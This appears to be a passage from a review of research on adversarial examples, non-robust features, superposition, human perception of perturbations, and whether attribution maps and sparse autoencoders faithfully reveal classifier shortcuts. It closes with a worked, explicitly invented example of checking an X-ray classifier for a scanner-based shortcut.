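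In one experiment, small networks learned to compress 100 features into 20 internal values and reconstruct them. When fewer features were active at a time, the networks packed in more of them and generally became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, although vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing. At the same sparsity, an ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as an adversarially trained one.

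For real images, Gorton and Lewis used the ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Researchers cannot count a real network's features directly, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct a layer's values from a few directions in a long learned list. The autoencoders reconstructed layers more accurately for more robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the standard network, strong attacks also raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351.

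Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other change that would make the values easier to rebuild. But adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features, and a network that drops many features has fewer to represent. Robustness could then be the cause of reduced superposition, and the fragile features in the data would be the original cause.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, separated the effect of packing from that of the data more cleanly. Each input in their artificial task contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. Because the rule is explicit, they could recompute the correct answer after every attack and count only real mistakes. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks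 succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks worked, and the perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between classes (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97).

Whether an attack transferred to a second network depended on whether both networks had arranged their classes in the same way. When strong correlations in the data forced the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with only 5% when the evidence for different classes varied independently and each network learned its own arrangement.

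This task has an exact rule that is robust to small input changes, and compression alone made the networks vulnerable. The linear classifiers of Tsipras and colleagues are vulnerable even though each feature has its own dimension. So neither fragile signals in the data nor superposition is necessary for vulnerability, and a real network could be vulnerable because of both. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient.

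Their results on photographs are harder to interpret. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects, such as a lower score for "horse" when the attack changed the predicted class from truck to car. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The high correlation is partly arithmetic, because when every class score depends on the same two numbers, changing one score must change the others in a nearly fixed pattern, whatever made the attack possible. The two-dimensional networks were also only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional ones.

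Without the narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under light weight decay (a standard penalty on large parameters) and 0.79 under heavy weight decay, which compressed the network's values into fewer effective dimensions. Overlap between the final class directions is therefore a poor predictor of attacks on the lightly penalised network. Overlaps in earlier layers might matter more, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study did not apply its formula to features recovered from those layers.

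### Observations that would separate the accounts

The theories disagree most clearly about what would happen in a network of unlimited size. If superposition is the main cause, a network with enough dimensions could give each feature its own direction and become robust without losing accuracy. But if the data resemble those of Tsipras and colleagues, robustness will reduce accuracy however large the network is. The loss of accuracy tends to be smaller in larger networks, but limited capacity could explain that as well as superposition can. A decisive test would vary the amount of superposition in a real network while keeping its capacity and training data fixed, and Gorton and Lewis say that no method for this exists yet.

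The relabelling experiment could be run on Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, using networks that arrange their classes differently. If a new network learned the correct rule from the relabelled examples, successful relabelling would no longer be good evidence that the data contain fragile signals. If it learned nothing, superposition alone would be a weaker explanation for the experiment's success on photographs.

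Researchers could study what adversarial training removes by using sparse autoencoders to find directions in a standard network and a robust one, then matching the two sets. The theory of fragile features predicts that many directions in the standard network have no counterpart in the robust one. If superposition causes the adversarial vulnerability instead, and the robust network has spare capacity, most of the directions should still be there, at wider angles to one another.

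Researchers could test whether the fragile signals are available early in training by saving a network at many points, computing perturbations from each saved copy, and repeating the relabelling experiment with each set. If a new network can learn to classify photographs from the earliest copies' perturbations, the fragile signals are among the first things a network learns, as they are in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues. The test would need fixed targets so that visible features could not produce the same result.

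## What people and explanation methods can recognise

By definition, people would not recognise a non-semantic feature as part of the class, but few of the experiments on networks tested whether this was true. Carter and colleagues did, and found that people shown 5% of an image's pixels barely beat guessing. Other researchers have tested people on adversarial images, and their results depend heavily on what counts as recognition. Someone who looks at coloured static and says "robin" without prompting has recognised something, but people who pick "robin" over "bagel" slightly more often than chance may do so only because they noticed some red.

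### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) ran eight online experiments, recruiting at least 200 people for each. They showed people images that had fooled a classifier and, in most of the experiments, asked them to guess the classifier's answer. Many of the images were "fooling images", patterns that other researchers had generated so that a network would assign them to a familiar class. In the first experiment, people saw 48 of these with two labels each, the network's label and one drawn at random from the labels of the other images. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

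The table shows how many people, and how many images, had above-chance agreement with the network in each experiment.

| Images | Choice | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Same 48 | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Same 48 | One of all 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| Same 48, asked "What is this?" | One of all 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
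| 8 images resembling television static | Which image fits a given label | 81% | 100% |
| 100 altered handwritten digits | Which wrong digit the network saw | 89% | 73% |
| 22 photographs with a small noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| 106 objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

These percentages do not measure how strongly people agreed with the network. With 48 labels to choose from, someone who guesses will match the network on one of the 48 images on average. Two matches (4%) are already above chance, and about a quarter of people would get at least two by guessing. The 88% in the third row could therefore be people who did not match the network on most of the images. More informatively, the network's label in that experiment was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by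 chance.

The 74% in the first experiment is also ambiguous. If people recognised some images and guessed at random on the rest, they must have recognised 48% of them. But a weak hunch about nearly every image could produce the same score. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people truly recognised most of the images, or could easily have named the classes without some idea of the options. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier cannot make that distinction because it has to return one of its labels.

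*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes even the weaker reading, finding that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the few labels available. For example, a person can match a golden blob to "bagel" rather than "pinwheel" without seeing a bagel. In five further experiments, agreement fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images, the alternative labels, the image generation method and the network's training data. People seldom chose the network's label even when several networks assigned it with high confidence, especially if the other labels also fitted the superficial features.

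Fooling images are also a poor guide to the faint signals in ordinary photographs, because their patterns are plainly visible. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see a gibbon in the best-known adversarial image, a panda with an imperceptible perturbation that makes a network label it a gibbon. They suggest that the limit may be eyesight, or even the monitor, which cannot always display such small changes. Magnifying the perturbation removes that limit, but Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that people still see no meaningful structure in it.

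### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether stronger perturbations could influence people who saw an image only briefly. They computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once. Each network had an extra first layer that blurred the image towards its edges, roughly as human vision does. The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then saw flickering black and white patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

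A perturbation might cause mistakes simply by making a picture harder to see. To check for this, the researchers also tested each kind of perturbation upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but no longer lined it up with the picture. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". Poor image quality alone would give them no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat".

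People chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage). The perturbations also increased errors when a correct answer was available. Many participants were tested on more than one pair, so there are 91 comparisons, each covering one person's accuracy on one pair. Accuracy was lower with the perturbation than without it in 69 of these, and lower than with an upside-down version of the perturbation in 61. If turning the perturbation upside down made no difference, the second figure should be about 45. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) put the loss of accuracy in this experiment at about 10% in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*.

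This is good evidence that some changes that mislead networks also influence human vision. But people could see these perturbations, which changed pixel values by 32 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with 8 or fewer in many experiments on non-robust features. The researchers noticed that the perturbations often weakened or strengthened edges and altered textures. With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original class. In the aeroplane condition, the bias towards the targeted class was statistically significant only for faster responses.

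Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used subtler changes, asked people to choose between perturbed images, and also report an influence on their choices. Forced choices of this kind can detect very small effects. Suppose a perturbation decides one choice in ten and people choose at random between two options in the other nine. They will choose the targeted answer 55% of the time, and 1,000 choices are enough to distinguish this from chance with some confidence. Such a result shows that the visual system can respond to a signal, but not that people recognise the signal as part of a dog.

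### Shapes that appear when perturbations are averaged

Menn and colleagues suspected that perturbations contain recognisable shapes hidden by noise, and that each network's perturbation shows only fragments of them. For each of 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, they computed ten perturbations on each of 270 networks, adding slightly different random noise to the photograph each time, and averaged the 2,700 results. The attacks pushed the networks away from the correct answer without targeting any other class.

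A perturbation from one network looked like noise, but the average across networks often showed the outline of the object in the photograph, such as a shark, with light and dark reversed. The researchers split the averaged perturbations into four sets of 50 and asked 12 people per set to choose a class for each from the list of 20. With this list, people recognised the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

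Averaged perturbations were also more effective attacks. At equal size, perturbations from a single network lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while averaged ones lowered it to 13.2%. Averaging therefore kept the part of the perturbation that works on many networks.

However, people recognised the object that was already in the photograph. An untargeted attack makes that object harder for a network to detect by reducing its contrast, which would naturally produce a negative of it. Averaging also removes whatever is specific to one network, so the experiment cannot show whether the removed part is meaningful.

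When Menn and colleagues next applied only the part of each perturbation inside the object's outline, accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%. When they applied only the background part, accuracy was 60.6% to 69.0%, even though the background covered more area. They treat everything inside the outline as recognisable to people, but that area also contains fine texture. The test therefore shows that the attacks work better on the object than on the background, but not that the object's shape is the reason.

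The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues used targeted attacks, for which the shapes were subtler. For example, averaging the perturbations that turned a Siamese cat into a "tiger" produced orange fur and stronger stripes, and a hen turned into a "cock" gained a larger, redder comb. For unrelated classes, such as a car and a snake, different networks made the change in different ways and the perturbations tended to cancel out. Menn and colleagues suggest that recognisable features partly explain why networks can learn from images that look mislabelled. Their test with people covered only untargeted attacks, so the evidence for this suggestion is much weaker than the 80.7% might imply.

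Patterns chosen to change a network's classification of many different pictures can also look meaningful. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, searched for one small pattern per class. They took a photograph from the class, such as one of an acorn, and looked for the 5% of its pixels that would make a network classify pictures of other things as acorns when pasted over them. The patterns produced the intended classification about 60% as often as real pictures of the class did. They contained recognisable objects or abstract shapes, sometimes with several copies of the same object.

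Some of that appearance comes from the photograph that supplied the pixels. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the search on a plain white image, which removes colour and texture, and still found shapes. They relied on their own judgement of the shapes and did not test whether other people could identify them. The patterns look very different from the scattered dots that Carter and colleagues found. Carter's search only had to preserve one network's answer for one picture, while Zhao's had to find a pattern that worked on many pictures. Elsayed and colleagues saw a similar trend in an example image of a cat, which looked less like a dog when they used fewer networks to compute the perturbation. A signal's appearance therefore depends partly on how many networks and images it must work on.

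### Signals, noise and artefacts

People may be unable to recognise some useful signals, even after researchers magnify or average them. Researchers first blamed adversarial errors on noise that networks had memorised, but the relabelling experiment suggested that some of these signals predict labels on new images. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) warns against concluding that the signals must therefore be real properties of the objects, because they might be artefacts.

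An artefact, in this sense, is a by-product of how a system processes its input, and it can carry real information. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source is, but its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light. Buckner also describes a forest on a cycling route in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. Although the aura was not a feature of the forest, it was an excellent sign that he was there.

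His mathematical example comes from the wave patterns used in frequency filters. A finite sum of smooth waves cannot reproduce a sudden jump exactly and overshoots next to it. The overshoot shows where the jump is, but the sum's value there is wrong. A network's calculations might create similar by-products that help it predict labels but don't correspond to any property of the object.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle posed by Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue", but people infer only that future emeralds will be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. This gives some reason to trust familiar categories but does not prove that unfamiliar ones are useless for prediction, and neural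 networks may have found some that work. Buckner speculates that such categories could help explain the networks' success at predicting how proteins fold, where useful patterns may be spread across a whole molecule and be too complex for people to grasp.

He raises two problems with dismissing such patterns as artefacts. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that people cannot. Those contrasts are real, so a pattern is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares. Similarly, compression traces are a nuisance to someone classifying birds but may be what someone identifying a photograph's source is looking for.

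Buckner also takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to people, but a fragile feature can still respond to part of something recognisable. His question therefore applies to only some non-robust features.

Buckner proposes testing for artefacts by triangulation, or looking for the same feature with methods that differ as much as possible. A feature that keeps appearing is less likely to be a by-product of any one method. The evidence is mixed. Networks of several designs learned from the same relabelled images, but Li and colleagues found that such features were much less useful to networks trained without labels.

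Buckner also suggests testing a feature by intervening on it. Treating the migraine would change nothing about the forest, whereas changing a real pattern in a protein might change how it folds. This test is hard to apply to photographs, because painting over a cat's ears in a picture does not change the cat, so even recognisable features would fail. He accepts that requiring the ability to intervene may be too strict for some sciences.

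### Faithful explanations and understandable ones

If a classifier uses these signals, a faithful explanation has to include them, whether or not they are artefacts. Ilyas and colleagues therefore expect faithful explanations of standard networks to look partly like nonsense. They warn that methods designed to produce sensible-looking explanations can hide signals the network uses. They argue that developers who want understandable explanations have to change how they train the network. Carter and colleagues similarly argue that if a network confidently classifies a small subset of scattered pixels, an explanation that shows those pixels is accurate, however odd it looks.

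Suppose a and b are the values of two neighbouring pixels in a photograph, and one classifier computes 10a − 8b while another computes a + b. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and when a equals b, both classifiers return 2a. But their gradients, which many attribution maps display, are very different.

| | 10a − 8b | a + b |
|---|---|---|
| Output when a = b | 2a | 2a |
| Attribution for the two pixels | 10 and −8 | 1 and 1 |
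| Largest shift from changing each pixel by up to ε | 18ε | 2ε |
| Attribution after averaging the two pixels | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Over a whole image, the first classifier's map would look speckled and the second's smooth. Averaging neighbouring values makes the two maps identical, so the averaged maps don't show that an adversary can shift the first classifier's output nine times as far as the second's.

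The example also shows that a map can be speckled even when the classifier has no useful non-semantic features. If a always equals b, the large opposing weights make the classifier fragile without improving its accuracy. In the two-feature model of Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, the fragile feature does improve accuracy. A real network's map could be speckled for either reason, and only a test of accuracy could distinguish them.

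Springer and colleagues are more optimistic that explanations can be understandable. They found signs that some non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable patterns, so they suggest that these features may be easier to interpret than adversarial perturbations make them look. A perturbation shows an efficient way to change a feature's value, which may look nothing like what the feature responds to in ordinary pictures. For example, a feature might compare a thin bright line with the darker fur beside it. The perturbation that reverses this feature would be a faint scratch, but the photographs in which the feature is strongest might all show whiskers.

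Showing the photographs could be a faithful and understandable explanation of a feature like that. It would not help with a feature that responds to an accident of the dataset, because the photographs might have nothing visible in common. Springer's experiments tested the networks' accuracy but not whether people could interpret the features, so how often each case occurs is unknown.

### Why robust models have cleaner maps

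Menn and colleagues informally explain why adversarial training produces cleaner attribution maps. Adversarial training roughly penalises large gradients, because a large gradient means that a small change to the image can alter the loss considerably. Noise in the gradient adds to the penalty without improving predictions, so training tends to remove it. When several pixels carry the same information, spreading the weight evenly over them also reduces the penalty. In the two-pixel example, the squared weights add up to 164 for the first classifier and 2 for the second, although both return the same output on smooth images. Even weights show more of a pattern, so the map looks more complete.

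In both kinds of network, the gradient gives the output's exact response to very small changes in the image, so a robust network's map is no more faithful. However, the robust network's behaviour is easier to describe. Its map may also remain accurate over a wider range of changes, which would be a practical advantage. Mouton and colleagues' kidney maps fit this idea, since the robust network's map stayed stable when they perturbed the scan.

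But that comparison does not test faithfulness. One way to test it would be to alter the highlighted parts of many scans and check whether the output changed as the map implied. The researchers also rescaled the maps to run from 0 to 1, so differences in brightness do not show how sensitive each network is overall. A clean map also does not guarantee that the network relies only on what people recognise, because Carter and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks could also be confident about meaningless sets of pixels.

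A hospital that makes diagnoses with a more accurate standard network could not use a robust network's clean maps to explain them. To use those maps as explanations, it would have to make the diagnoses with the robust network too and accept any loss of accuracy. Mouton and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would prefer the more accurate model or the more understandable one, and propose asking clinicians in realistic settings.

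### Networks with planted shortcuts

Researchers can test explanation methods on networks whose shortcuts they already know. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added artificial signals to training images so that the signals predicted the label, and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on these signals. They then tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who did not know what the signal was.

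One study tested methods that measure a network's response to a concept the user names, methods that rank the training images by their influence on a prediction, and attribution maps. All three were ineffective when the user did not know what signal had been planted, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. An ordinary-looking attribution map therefore does not guarantee that a network is free of shortcuts. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a planted signal when it did not.

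When a classifier relies on background blur, an attribution map can mark the background as important but cannot show that the relevant property is blur rather than colour or scenery. A concept-based method can test for blur only if the user thinks of it. Non-semantic features are even harder to recognise, because people may have no name for them and may see nothing unusual in the highlighted region. Attribution maps were more helpful in DeGrave and colleagues' study of COVID-19 detectors because some of the shortcuts were visible objects in one place, such as the side markers.

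### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton and Lewis used to study superposition, split a layer's values into many features, and the user doesn't have to name a concept in advance. Researchers then try to interpret each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which could in principle reveal a shortcut that nobody had suspected.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear classifiers to sort texts from 18 datasets into two classes. The classifiers used 131,072 features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the datasets contained only one class, so a classifier could often predict a text's label just by detecting which dataset it came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy from the sparse features, compared with 86.4% from the layer's original values.

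To find out which features the main classifier's success might owe to particular datasets, Fomin retrained it with one dataset left out at a time. For each feature he then calculated

retention = lowest value, over all the datasets, of [ weight without that dataset ÷ weight with all datasets ]

A retention near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. In a second language model, the share was 44%.

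The share depends on the cut-off, and in the first model it ranged from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Low retention also does not prove that a feature is a shortcut, because a feature can lose weight when another feature with the same information replaces it. Removing all 14 shortcut features lowered the classifier's AUC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin attributes the small drop to other features compensating, and does not claim that the 14 features caused the classifier's weaker performance on new datasets.

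The experiment also shows that an understandable feature can be a shortcut. For example, Fomin describes features that respond to email formatting. Anyone can recognise these features, but they may only identify the dataset that contains emails. Six of the 14 shortcuts were active much more often in one class than in the other, so they would have looked legitimate in a simple comparison of the classes.

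Fomin then used retention to adjust the explanations. In a linear classifier, a feature's contribution to the score is its activation times its weight, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contribute 3. Fomin multiplied this contribution by the feature's retention. With a retention of 0.1, the feature in this example would appear in the explanation with a value of 0.3. The adjustment changed the list of the 20 most important features for 98.1% of 1,000 texts.

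The adjusted list may better show which evidence would still count on new data. But the classifier's score included the full 3, so the adjusted explanation is less faithful to what the classifier computed. The original list is better for finding shortcuts, since the adjustment plays them down.

### Checking a suspected feature

Every kind of explanation can miss a signal or point to the wrong one, so an investigator needs to test any feature it suggests. Suppose a network detects pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals, and an investigator suspects that it relies on faint, fine detail produced by one hospital's scanner. The invented figures below are balanced accuracies, so guessing would score 50% at any hospital.

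| Test images | Original network | Network retrained without fine detail | Network trained on fine detail alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two hospitals, unaltered | 90% | – | – |
| Same two hospitals, fine detail removed | 70% | 87% | – |
| Same two hospitals, fine detail only | – | – | 78% |
| Third hospital, same processing as in training | 72% | 80% | 52% |

1. **Locate the signal.** An attribution map or a sparse autoencoder can suggest where to look, but the investigator should then edit the images. She swaps the fine detail between X-rays from the two hospitals that have the same diagnosis, and as a control swaps it between X-rays from the same hospital. If the first swap changes 15% of the network's answers and the second only 2%, the network is responding to something in the fine detail that differs between hospitals. To find out whether the signal is non-semantic, she can magnify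 it and ask radiologists to match it to a diagnosis, making sure that brightness or contrast does not give the answer away.

2. **Remove it.** She applies the same filter to every test image, and accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. But a new network trained and tested on filtered images scores 87%, so the fine detail adds only about three points when the network can learn from everything else.

3. **Isolate it.** A network trained on the fine detail alone scores 78%. The signal is therefore informative, but much of its information must also be available elsewhere in the image. Using one filter for every X-ray keeps the filter itself from leaking the diagnosis.

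4. **Test on data from another source.** The investigator chooses a third hospital that uses the same scanner for sick and healthy patients. The original network scores 72% there and the one retrained without fine detail scores 80%, although the original did better at the first two hospitals. The network that uses only fine detail is close to guessing. Together these results suggest that the fine detail is a shortcut. If that network had instead scored about 78% at the third hospital as well, the signal might be a real sign of disease that radiologists have not learned to see.

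The first three checks require editing or filtering the signal. An investigator who cannot separate the signal from the rest of the image can still use the design of Zech and colleagues, which varies how well the hospital an image came from predicts pneumonia in the training data.
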